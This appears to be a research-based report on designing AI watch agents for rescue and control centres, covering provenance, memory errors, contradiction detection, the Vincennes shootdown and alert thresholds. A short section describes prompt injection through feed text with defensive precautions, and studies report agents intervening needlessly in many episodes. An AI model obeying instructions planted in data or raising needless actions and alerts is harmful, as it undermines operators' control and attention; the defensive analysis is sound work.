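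The rule table and Sonnet 5 differed in diagnosis. The rule table named the cause in 2 of the 15 dangerous episodes, and Sonnet 5 named it in all 15. This result is more relevant to a watch agent, whose job is to tell an operator what is going on. But the comparison favors the model, because Alhazmi counted an episode as correct if the model named the right cause in any of its calls. Its final diagnosis was less accurate, and an operator would have read its wrong diagnoses as well as the right ones. The rule table was also meant to respond to alarms, not to explain them.

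Alhazmi's most useful finding for designers is that the model acted more reliably on product grade when the summary included the difference between target and measurement. The original summary gave the margin to each safety limit and the projected time until the plant would reach it, but for product grade it listed only the target and the current measurement side by side. The model corrected the grade in six of the nine episodes where it should have. In the other three it did nothing, and the grade stayed 13.6 percentage points from its target. Alhazmi then added a line giving the difference, which the model could have calculated from the two numbers it already had, and the model acted in all nine.

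A rescue centre's summary should therefore report that a call is five minutes overdue, that a boat will reach the rocks in two hours and that the boat's radar and transponder positions are a mile apart, so that the model does not have to work these out from raw entries. Such a summary shares part of the limitation of rule-based alarms, since it can report only the kinds of deviation somebody thought of in advance. Tool queries can help find other deviations only if the model makes the relevant ones.

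Alhazmi also removed the program that checked the proposals, and Sonnet 5 still kept all 39 episodes within limits. Results from a second simulated plant suggest that staying within limits without checks depends on the model. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) ran 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant when no agent intervened. With checks in place, agents built on three of their four models cut this to between five and eight. With the fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times without checks, 7 times when fixed rules checked the proposals and 15 times when a language model checked them. At least for a weak model, the freshness check and any other safeguards should be ordinary programs.

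No operator took part in either experiment, so neither tested whether someone busy answering the phone would notice the diagnosis, believe it or act on it. Alhazmi also made no comparison with human operators. Across the four model configurations, the model intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. Only one of those interventions did harm in the simulation, but if a watch agent sent as many needless alerts, they would use up the officer's attention, and the officer might stop reading them. The simulation also applied every action three minutes after calling the model, however long the model took. Alhazmi added noise to the instruments but no false readings, whereas some sources in a rescue centre are wrong.

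### A record for every item

Both the check and the log require provenance, which is a record of each item's source, when it was true and how it was processed. Hildebrandt asks that every tool result include its source, its time, the query that produced it and the scope of that query. An agent should not report that a valve is closed without giving the source and time of that information. For the drifting boat, the record might look like this:

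| Item | Source | True at | Query | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving at 1.5 knots towards the shore | Transponder | 02:14:50 | Latest report from this boat | Observation |
| Wind blowing onshore | Harbour weather station | 02:10 | Latest reading | Observation |
| Skipper promised to call by 02:10 | Officer's note in the radio log | 01:50 | Entries with the boat's name since midnight | Report of what somebody said |
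| No call since 01:50 | Radio log | 02:15 | Same search | Observation, if the log is complete |
| The boat is adrift | Agent | 02:15 | None: rests on the four items above | Inference |

The query matters most for the fourth item. If the officer misspelled the boat's name when logging the skipper's call back, a search by name finds nothing, and "no call" is wrong. The officer can see that possibility only if the record shows what the agent searched for.

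The last column separates what an instrument or a person reported from what the agent concluded. An officer can check an observation against its source, but has to check an inference by going through the items it is based on. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* treats the sequence of queries and results as something the agent must deliver with its answer. A reviewer can then judge whether the evidence was enough for what the agent proposed, and whether the queries could have distinguished between explanations. An onshore wind, for example, is equally consistent with a drifting boat and a fishing boat that is working normally.

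### How memory turns a guess into a fact

A watch lasts for hours and the context window is limited, so the agent has to condense what it has seen into notes, which also pass from one shift to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains the picture for a group of warships. The relieving officer inherits a current picture that mixes the agent's inferences with observations without labelling them, so the officer can't tell them apart or judge how far to trust the picture. The notes also influence what the agent does next, so it is no longer quite the system that its testers examined.

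*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which condense conversations into stored facts. When given a casual remark that Alice had been promoted, both products recorded every time that she had administrator rights. A simpler store that kept the original words never did this. Kwon then had agents decide on access requests using such notes. The agents followed a confidently worded note whether or not it named a source, and even when the source was a forged official record. When the note said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, they granted far fewer requests.

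Adding the label "unverified" did not reliably help, and some models ignored it. When told to distrust the note, the agents referred every case to a person, even when the note was right. The three models that Kwon tested made the right decision every time when they had a staff directory to consult as a second source. However, the scenarios were artificial and the directory was always correct, which a real second source may not be.

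In a rescue centre, the agent might note at 23:00 that a boat could be the one that had engine trouble last week. After the midnight handover, its memory records that the boat has engine trouble, and at 02:15 the agent treats this as evidence that the boat is adrift. The column marked "kind" helps the officer, but Kwon's results suggest that a label alone won't stop the model from relying on the note. The memory also has to keep the original wording, including "could be", and the agent should query the source again before using an old note in an alert.

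Some newer memory designs build this separation into storage. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) keeps sourced facts apart from inferences that later evidence may revise. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) stores typed records instead of plain text and reports better scores than existing systems on two tests of long-term memory. Such storage doesn't solve everything, because a statement that combines several well-supported facts can itself have no support, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out. For example, the log may show a blocked filter at 01:50 and the transponder a slow boat at 02:15, but together they don't establish that the boat is "drifting because of the blocked filter". The skipper may have cleared the filter and gone back to fishing.

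### Text that acts as an instruction

Text in a feed can act as an instruction to the model, because the model receives data and instructions in the same form. Richard and colleagues add that checking the format of incoming text does not establish that its content is safe. The record of sources also helps here, because the software can use it to identify text that came from outside.

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, set out the usual precautions in a design for the Brazilian armed forces:

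- Keep text from outside sources separate, so that it cannot change how the agent treats trusted ones.
- Accept instructions only from people whose identity the system has verified, and log each one.
- Give the agent only the data and tools that its task needs.
- Watch for actions that depart from the task the agent was given, and pass them to a person for review.
- Require a person's approval before a recommendation has any practical effect.

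Software outside the model has to enforce the approval step and the limits on tools, such as the read-only access described earlier. If they exist only in the model's instructions, other text the model reads can undermine them.

### One agent or several

Several agents could share the watch, each reading one kind of source. Hildebrandt describes such an arrangement for a nuclear power station, in which agents and operators share chat rooms alongside the normal control room. Each agent has a duty and a limit, and all of them have read-only access and do not operate the plant.

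| Role | What it does | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Maintains the overall picture, asks the specialists for evidence and writes short briefings | Give plant commands, or present a disagreement as agreement |
| Alarm monitor | Reports changes in the alarms, with times | Infer a cause without explicit evidence |
| Procedure agent | Finds the relevant procedures and their conditions | State that a condition is met without current plant data |
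| Conversation listener | Summarises the operators' discussion and what they have undertaken to do | Treat informal speech as established fact |
| Safety reviewer | Challenges weak claims and old readings | Raise alarm without evidence |

The limits exist because a model that sounds like a specialist tends to start giving general advice. A procedure agent that has just found the right page may go on to recommend a strategy, although it has no particular knowledge of the plant's state.

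Free conversation between agents goes wrong in several other ways. If every agent receives every message, several answer at once without seeing each other's replies. In an echo loop, agents fill the conversation with replies to each other that add no new information. False consensus arises when agents adopt each other's wording and their disagreement disappears before anyone has checked the evidence. Agents in separate side discussions can end up with conflicting information. For example, those looking at procedures may assume a pump is available when those looking at alarms have already established that it isn't. Agents can also lose facts each time they summarize information for each other.

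Hildebrandt's main remedy is to control who speaks. A directed message goes to one named agent and wakes nobody else. An agent with nothing to add sends a pass that states the reason, such as a question outside its role or insufficient evidence. The system logs the pass without triggering further replies, which makes it possible to distinguish an agent that looked and found nothing from one that never received the question. Other controls include a turn limit, a regular step in which the agents reconcile their accounts, and a pause button for the operator. The operator also needs a quick way to catch up after an absence.

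Hildebrandt supports this design with research on conversation, teamwork and automation but has not tested it in an experiment, so nobody knows yet whether the controls work or whether operators could follow such a room under pressure. Hildebrandt also recommends several agents only where the work divides into separate streams, and considers a single agent with good tools easier to check and supervise. A single agent seems better suited to a night watch with one officer and four sources. A large emergency operations centre, with separate desks for weather, transport and medical care, has a better reason to use several.

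Even a single agent can fail without anyone noticing. It may be slow, cut off from a feed or running on a smaller model than usual, and on the screen this looks the same as a quiet night. Hildebrandt proposes that the display show each agent's status, its delay, and when it last received context and a tool result. In the rescue centre, an officer who saw "radar last read at 01:40" on the display at 02:15 could tell that the agent's silence was not evidence that there were no new radar contacts.

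## Finding contradictions between sources

Once the agent has items with known sources and times, it can compare them. A contradiction is two or more items in the picture that cannot all be true at the stated time. Operators easily miss contradictions because the display merges positions and leaves out much of the log.

### Six kinds of contradiction

| Kind | Example | Common explanations |
|---|---|---|
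| Two identities for one object | The traffic log calls a radar echo a ferry, and the transponder at the same spot calls it a tanker | A typing mistake, or two ships that software merged |
| One identity for two objects | Two trawlers several miles apart broadcast the same identity number | A wrongly programmed transponder, or a number that the system has reused |
| Impossible movement | A yacht covers ten miles in ten minutes | Interference, a late message, or two yachts under one number |
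| A report against a sensor | A skipper reports being at anchor, and the transponder shows four knots | A dragging anchor, or a call from a different boat |
| A plan against the current state | The roster has the lifeboat out on exercise, and its transponder is at the berth | A cancelled exercise, or a transponder left ashore |
| An old value against a new one | The log gives four people aboard at 01:50 and six at 02:20 | A correction, a misheard call, or two people picked up |

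These kinds of contradiction overlap. For instance, impossible movement is often the first sign that two objects share an identity. Sorting contradictions by kind is still useful because each kind suggests different explanations and a different person to ask.

Plans that no longer match and values that have changed often involve no mistake. For example, the roster is out of date because somebody cancelled the exercise. But the new value can also be wrong. If the officer misheard the call at 02:20, a rule that always keeps the latest entry would replace a correct number with a wrong one.

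### Differences that are not contradictions

In many apparent contradictions on the screen, both items are true but refer to different times, use different units or define a word differently. An agent that reported all of these would soon annoy the operator.

Differences of time are the most common. Suppose two sources put a boat a distance $d$ apart, at times $t_1$ and $t_2$. The positions contradict each other only if

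$$d > v_{\max}\,|t_2 - t_1| + k\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the boat's top speed, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the typical errors of the two instruments, and $k$ is the number of standard deviations to allow, for example three. Take the boat that a transponder put at 6.0 miles along the coast and radar at 7.0, with errors of 0.05 and 0.2. If both readings are from the same moment, the formula allows a gap of 0.62 miles, so the one-mile gap is a contradiction. If the radar reading is four minutes older and the boat can do eight knots, the formula allows 1.15 miles and the contradiction disappears. With a reading half an hour old, the test allows more than four miles and will hardly ever find anything. Stale data therefore hides contradictions as well as causing false ones.

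Units are easier, as long as each source states them. A wind speed of 20 from a station that reports in metres per second is 39 knots.

Definitions are harder to reconcile because no formula converts one into another. "In port" can mean tied up at a berth, at anchor in the harbour or anywhere inside the port's legal limits. "Six on board" may or may not include the crew. The rescue centre has to write down what each source means by these terms, and the agent has to ask when an entry is ambiguous.

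### A cargo ship in two places

A cargo ship's transponder gives positions 18 nautical miles apart at 10:00 and 10:12. The radio log has the ship in port at 10:05. The agent can deal with these conflicting reports in six steps.

1. **Extract the claims, each with a time and a place.** There are three: the position at 10:00, the position at 10:12 and "in port" at 10:05.
2. **Normalise them.** The agent puts all times on one clock and all distances in nautical miles, and turns "in port" into an area on the chart. In this example the 10:00 position lies inside that area.
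3. **Match claims about the same thing.** Both transponder reports carry the same identity number. The log has only a name, and two ships can share a name, so this match is probable but not certain.
4. **Test whether the claims can all be true.** Covering 18 miles in 12 minutes takes 90 knots, and few cargo ships exceed 25. The log fits the 10:00 position but not the 10:12 one, because leaving port at 10:05 would take more than 150 knots.
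5. **List the explanations.**
6. **Name the check that would decide between them.**

Two of the three claims favour the port, but they may not be independent. The officer may have typed "in port" after looking at the 10:00 symbol on the display, in which case the log adds no evidence. The agent can rule this out only if the log entry records how the officer knew.

For the last two steps, it helps to write down what each explanation predicts:

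| Explanation | Radar at the 10:12 position | The harbour office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A second ship is broadcasting the same number | An echo | The ship is here |
| The 10:12 report is an old one that arrived late with a new time | No echo | The ship is here |
| Interference with satellite navigation gave a false position | No echo | The ship is here |
| The ship is at sea, and the log and the 10:00 position are wrong | An echo | The ship is not here |

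The agent should query the radar first, since it can do this itself in a few seconds. An echo could also be some unrelated ship, and no echo means little if the radar doesn't reach that far. After an echo, a phone call to the harbour office separates the two remaining explanations. Without an echo, the call doesn't help, because the office would give the same answer whether the cause was a late report or interference. The agent should then look at neighbouring ships, since interference usually shifts several at once. It can also check whether a late report is plausible. At 15 knots the ship needs 72 minutes to cover 18 miles, so a report that really dated from 08:48 would fit an arrival at 10:00.

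The contradiction is not urgent while the ship is safe, and whether to interrupt the officer depends on the alert threshold. But if the ship sends a distress call at 10:20, the centre needs to know which position to send the lifeboat to.

### Which steps need a language model

Ordinary software could have found the 90 knots by comparing each report with the last one under the same number, but a language model is needed for the log.

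| Step | Fixed rules handle | A language model handles |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Positions, speeds and readings | Statements in notes, such as "tied up at the north quay" |
| Normalise | Clocks, units and coordinates | What "in port" means in a particular entry |
| Match | Identity numbers and nearby positions | Misspelled names and descriptions such as "the blue trawler" |
| Test | Distances, speeds and sums | Whether two statements in words can both be true |
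| List explanations | A standard list for each kind | Explanations that depend on the log or the weather |
| Name the check | A prepared table for common cases | Unusual cases |

Matching claims by subject before testing them for contradictions saves most of the work. Two hundred claims form 19,900 pairs, but if they concern 40 boats with five claims each, only the 400 pairs about the same boat are worth testing. Rules can test these at once, so the model has to look only at the pairs that fail and those that involve text.

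Letting the model do everything is simpler to build, and it can work on easy cases. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o to a laboratory model of a reactor that has water loops and uses electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. When they gave GPT-4o faulty data, such as negative flow rates, it flagged the readings as inconsistent. They give no detection rate, and a rule that flow cannot be negative would also have caught the negative flow rates.

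A longer example in the paper is less encouraging. The model received the idle plant's current readings and a simulation's forecast for a higher power level that the user was considering. It reported that the heaters, at 27 °C, were "not operating at the required power level" because the forecast had them at about 90 °C. The temperatures differed because no one had raised the power yet, not because of a fault. The model also missed a small but real discrepancy: the voltage and current multiply to 26 watts, but the summary gave the total power as 0.00 kilowatts instead of 0.03. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones would probably do better, but a state summary with dated items and calculations already done would have prevented both errors.

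A model may also explain away a real mismatch, as in Davidovic's example of the vehicle with two speeds. The contradiction should therefore stay open until a check resolves it, however plausible the explanation.

### When several agents share the reading

Earlier tests of how language models handle contradictions, such as *WikiContradict* and *ContraDoc* from 2024, gave one model the conflicting passages and asked about them. A watch agent first has to find the conflicting reports, and if several agents divide the feeds, each may see only one of those reports.

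Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested whether agents notice conflicting numbers. They took 11 tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of company documents and writes a report on the warning signs. In each folder they changed only some appearances of a recurring number, which created 73 conflicts in all. The agents received the ordinary task instructions, with no hint that numbers might conflict. A conflict counted as detected if the report pointed it out, called for somebody to reconcile it and compared the two figures correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the reports.

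GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under three policies, with about the same spending. Under one policy, a single agent did everything. Under optional delegation, a lead agent could read the documents itself and also create workers. Under mandatory delegation, workers each read their own part of the folder, and the lead saw only their reports.

| Policy | Both numbers retrieved | Both numbers reached the lead | Conflict detected |
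|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Mandatory delegation | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Agents required to delegate found the most pairs but detected the fewest conflicts. The largest loss came when workers reported to the lead. Between them, the workers had read both numbers in 301 cases but reported both in only 106. A worker that reads that revenue was 40 million has no reason to mention it if nothing else in its part of the folder disagrees.

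Zhang and colleagues then grouped the cases by whether one worker had read both conflicting numbers. When one had, mandatory delegation detected 34.2 per cent of conflicts, against 22.5 per cent for a single agent on the same cases. When the two numbers were split between workers, it detected 10.0 per cent, against 18.9 per cent for the single agent. Even when both numbers reached the lead, it flagged 52 of the 72 pairs that came from one worker but only 6 of the 35 that came in separate reports. Some of these differences may reflect how hard the cases were, because each case's group depended on what the workers had read.

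The single agent also did poorly. It saw both numbers half the time and flagged only about a third of those pairs. Reading everything is evidently not enough unless the agent sets out to compare, which is a reason to use an explicit procedure like the one for the cargo ship.

The advantage of optional delegation is harder to interpret. All three models did best under it, but the two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and each model's workers reported a complete pair in only one case out of 146, so the workers' findings were not what helped these models. The single agent made 71 detections out of 438, against 58 with mandatory delegation, but these results come from only 11 tasks, and Haiku did slightly better with mandatory delegation than alone.

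A rescue centre's feeds keep changing, unlike the documents in this experiment, and their contradictions often involve positions and words as well as numbers. Zhang and colleagues used small models, and stronger ones might notice more. A fixed budget per task limited how often the agents could reread, and an instruction to look for conflicts would probably have raised every score. Mandatory delegation also combined several restrictions, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered performance.

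The loss between workers and lead could still happen on a watch. One agent reads the transponders and reports a cargo ship under way. Another reads the log, which places the same ship in port, and mentions no problems. Neither has made a mistake, but nobody learns that the sources conflict. It would be better to divide the work by ship or stretch of coast, so that one agent sees every source on the same object. Workers could also pass on the claims themselves, with times and sources, for fixed rules to compare. Zhang and colleagues did not test either remedy, but both address the step where the pairs were lost.

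### Right answers from a wrong picture

An agent group can answer the officer's question correctly and still leave an error in its shared notes. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, using medical cases and disaster reports. In the disaster cases, they divided the facts among agents representing emergency services, hospitals, transport authorities and local government. They then gave one agent misleading evidence and added misleading facts to the shared notes.

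Averaged over seven models and three sets of cases, the groups of agents answered correctly 64.7 per cent of the time. They identified the agent with the misleading evidence only 14.3 per cent of the time, and their score for reconstructing the true situation was 43.1 per cent. Their answers were often right because the question did not involve the false facts. Wan and colleagues asked for a broader treatment plan in 100 medical cases where the answer was right but false information remained. In 43 of them, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts.

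Dividing true information among agents also hurt performance. With GPT-4o and no misleading facts, the score for reconstructing the situation was about 34 per cent lower than for a model that had all the information, while the answers were only 7 to 12 per cent worse. In 1985 the psychologists Stasser and Titus showed a similar weakness in human groups, which struggle to pool facts that only one member knows.

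Wan and colleagues propose ReGround, a procedure that first hides the shared notes and looks for pairs of agents whose evidence conflicts. It then asks the remaining agents which side their own evidence supports. The less-supported agents become suspects, and the system scores them against the others' evidence to find the unreliable one. Finally, it splits the shared notes into single facts and keeps only those that the trusted agents' evidence supports. With GPT-5 on the disaster cases, this raised identification of the misleading source from 18 to 84 per cent and correct answers from 68 to 81 per cent. ReGround improved all three measures for every model.

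Agents that saw the shared notes before discussing their own evidence benefited little when the notes were right and consistently did worse when the notes were wrong. A watch agent should therefore compare the raw feeds before it reads the merged picture or its own earlier notes.

ReGround's support rule is a poor fit for a rescue centre because it removes facts that nobody else can confirm, and the most important fact may come from a single weak radio call. Counting support also fails when sources share a fault, as the three airspeed tubes on Air France 447 did. In the main tests, exactly one agent was misleading, and the procedure could rely on that. ReGround still helped when several agents had misleading information, but performance rose only from 45 to 61 per cent. It seems safer for a watch agent to search for conflicts as ReGround does, but to mark unsupported facts as unconfirmed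 instead of deleting them.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, but the ship's own computers showed it climbing normally the whole time. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, reconstructed the seven-minute encounter from data tapes and testimony.

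| Time (UTC) | The airliner, as the ship's system recorded it | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 miles away at 2,500 feet, with track number 4474 | |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military identification signal and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | A radio warning to the aircraft gives its altitude as 7,000 feet |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, now with number 4131 | An operator briefly selects track 4474, which is now an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots |
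| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reports of falling altitude begin at about 15 miles |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | A supervisor recalls seeing 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending. The captain fires |

The change of number may explain the false reports. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, the captain asked for an update on 4474, the airliner's old number, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true, but the number now belonged to a US Navy jet descending to an aircraft carrier.

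This exchange is not in the released text of the investigation, which has many deletions. Fogarty blamed stress, and suggested that crew members who were sure of an attack unconsciously made the data fit it. The investigation ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not cover a question about 4474. Dotterway's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992) compared the crew's recollections with the system data and found support for the captain's account of a second aircraft.

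The speeds support the mix-up explanation, since 445 knots is close to the other aircraft's 448 and far from the airliner's 380. The altitude evidence is less clear. Fogarty points out that the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, 33 seconds after the missile hit it, so some of the crew may have remembered the wrong moment.

A contradiction check would have caught the problem without having to settle this. Track 4474 was 44 miles north-east of the ship at 06:48 and 110 miles south-east of it at 06:52. Those positions are about 134 miles apart, which implies a speed of about 2,000 knots. The rule that catches the cargo ship would also have flagged this jump and shown that the number had moved to another aircraft.

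Other checks were available:

- **Altitude.** The crew's own radio warnings gave 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. A comparison of these figures, or of the system's data, with the spoken reports of a descent would have exposed the conflict.
- **Identity.** The system never attached a military signal to the airliner. The signal appeared on a separate indicator, which the operator had left pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Its likely source was a military aircraft on the ground.
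- **Schedule.** A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and did not find it. Cox puts this down partly to the dark room, the late departure and a difference of time zones. The flight was due out at 09:50 Iranian time and left at 10:17, which was 09:47 on the clock that Cox uses.

The captain of the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, also made a better assessment, judging the aircraft no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Cox writes that the captain assumed the cruiser had the better picture and did not pass the assessment on. The conflicting assessments were never compared, much as the split pairs in Zhang's experiment never reached the lead.

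The wrong version then reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts the investigation's findings with the first statement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour. His figure was the crew's 445 knots converted to miles an hour. The recorded speed was 380 knots, or 437 miles an hour.

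Senior officers disagreed about whether the right altitude would have changed the decision. Crowe wrote in a letter attached to the investigation that one piece of information was unlikely to have settled it. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if the ship's system had been the only source of information.

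Any check would have had to be quick, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. A language model could have taken most of that time to generate an answer. A fixed rule could have compared the numbers at once, but the captain also needed to see the result. His large screens could not show altitude, and Crowe recommended that the navy look into displaying whether a contact was ascending or descending.

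## Setting when the agent should interrupt the operator

Once the agent has found the cargo ship in two places, it can interrupt the officer, hold the finding for a quieter moment or just log it. Each interruption takes attention from other work, and an officer who gets too many will start to ignore them. Signal detection theory is the usual tool for this choice. It measures separately how well a detector distinguishes real problems from harmless ones and how readily it raises an alert.

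### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose the agent scores how strongly the items in each comparison conflict. Real contradictions mostly score high and harmless differences mostly score low, but the scores overlap because a late report can look alarming and a real conflict can look mild. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups of scores, and the threshold is the score at which the agent alerts. An engineer can quickly lower the threshold to reduce misses, but this increases false alarms. Raising sensitivity is much harder because it requires better data or better reasoning.

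The hit rate $H$ is the share of real contradictions that bring an alert, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of harmless comparisons that bring one. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. A detector that guesses has a $d'$ of 0, and one with a $d'$ of 5 is nearly perfect.

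Neither rate tells the officer how likely an alert is to be correct. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), which also depends on the base rate $b$, the share of comparisons that involve a real contradiction:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{H\,b}{H\,b + F\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 comparisons in a watch, and 10 of them involve a real contradiction. With a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, it reports 9 of the 10 and raises about 100 false alerts. It is right in 99 per cent of its comparisons, but about 92 per cent of its alerts are wrong because harmless comparisons far outnumber real contradictions.

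| Setting | Real contradictions reported, of 10 | False alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Tighter threshold, false-alarm rate 0.0009 | 6.9 | 9 | 43% |
| Original threshold and an independent second check | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Original threshold and a second check that repeats 80% of the false alerts | 8.6 | 80 | 10% |

The tighter threshold removes most of the false alerts, but the sensitivity stays at 3.6, so the hit rate drops to about 0.69 and the agent misses two more real contradictions. The independent check passes 95 per cent of the true alerts and 10 per cent of the false ones. It gives a slightly better predictive value and loses far fewer real contradictions, but only if its errors are independent of the agent's.

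### Why asking the model twice adds little

If the model raised a false alert because it took "in port" to mean tied up at a berth, a second call to the same model will probably misread the log entry the same way, even though that is the easiest second check to run.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly the errors of AI voters correlate. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. When they sampled one model several times, the errors had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single one. The errors of open-weight models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplified model,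 if each voter is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors correlate at 0.6, even an unlimited number of voters gets 14 per cent of cases wrong.

The same loss shows up in numerical estimates. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in a model's errors is common to all its answers to a question, then $N$ answers are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a median $\rho$ of 0.906 across 15 open-weight models. Thirty answers were therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones, and two calls would be worth 1.05. Letting the models debate brought their answers 93 per cent closer together without reducing the error they shared, so an officer who took agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

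Changing the model helps somewhat, but not reliably. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more of the same mistakes as one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. A mixture of frontier and open-weight judges gave the most independent information.

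All of these experiments gave every model the same material. A check that uses different evidence is much more likely to be independent. For example, how a model interpreted the log does not affect whether radar shows an echo at the cargo ship's second position.

### The 70 per cent rule and its limits

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) gives the best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help people. It combined 35 data points from 20 studies and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when the aid's reliability was below roughly 0.70.

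Applying this figure directly to a watch agent would be a mistake. Reliability here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, and in experiments of this kind problems often occur in about half the trials. By that measure, the agent with 100 false alerts is 99 per cent reliable and passes easily, and an agent that never alerted would score 99.9 per cent.

Predictive value is a better guide, and people respond to it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people worked with an imperfect aid while doing another task. As the predictive value of alarms rose, people more often followed them without checking and less often checked them. The two trends crossed at a predictive value of about 70 per cent, though the data on checking came from only three studies.

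What people should do depends on the costs. Schuler also sets out a rule for when checking pays. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $M$ the difference between catching a real problem and missing it, and $W$ the difference between dismissing a false alert and acting on it. Then an alert is worth checking when

$$\frac{c}{M} < \text{PPV} < 1 - \frac{c}{W}$$

Checking an alert is best when the chance that it is right falls within a middle range. Below this range it is better to ignore the alert, and above it to act at once. If a check takes one minute, a missed problem leads to an hour of searching and a needless response wastes 20 minutes, the range runs from about 2 to 95 per cent. By this rule the officer should check even alerts that are right 8 per cent of the time.

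That conclusion may not hold, because the rule treats each alert separately and assumes that the officer checks the hundredth as carefully as the first. In a twelve-hour watch, the officer would get about 109 alerts, or roughly one every seven minutes, and checking them would take nearly two hours.

### Whether false alarms or misses do more harm

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alerting system. Compliance is responding when an alert comes, and reliance is not checking the raw data while the system is silent. If false alarms damaged only compliance and misses damaged only reliance, a designer could favor the kind of error whose damage the job tolerates better.

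*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment in which 32 students did a joystick tracking task while monitoring a gauge. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60 per cent reliable. One of the unreliable aids raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, and the other missed 32 failures but never raised a false alarm.

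The students whose aid gave false alarms did worse on the gauge, with a sensitivity of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for those whose aid missed failures and 3.03 for those without an aid. They also took about twice as long to respond. Even when their aid was silent, they tracked worse than the group with the perfect aid, although its silence was always correct. The false alarms had apparently damaged their trust in the whole system.

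A 2007 experiment suggests the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that would pass too close. For one group of 12 pilots, the warnings had as many false alarms as misses. For another 12, a lower warning threshold produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts much better, with a sensitivity of 3.38 against 1.89, and kept the cursor on target slightly better.

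Differences between the studies help reconcile these results. Wickens and Colcombe's warnings were right about 70 per cent of the time even at the lower threshold, whereas false alarms in the earlier experiment reduced this predictive value to 56 per cent. The earlier study also used a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, so checking it took more effort. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots improved so much in sensitivity that the researchers could not fully explain it. They compared different groups of pilots in separate experiments, and they warn against extending the benefit to rare events, where the predictive value may be far below one half.

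An agent's failures to alert may matter more than their small number suggests. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people followed alarms without checking about 25 per cent less often when the share of correct alarms fell from 90 to 70 per cent. Their unchecked reliance on silence dropped by the same amount when the share of correct silences fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. The people in the experiment could find out when the aid had missed something, but an officer on a quiet watch may not discover a miss until a family reports a boat overdue.

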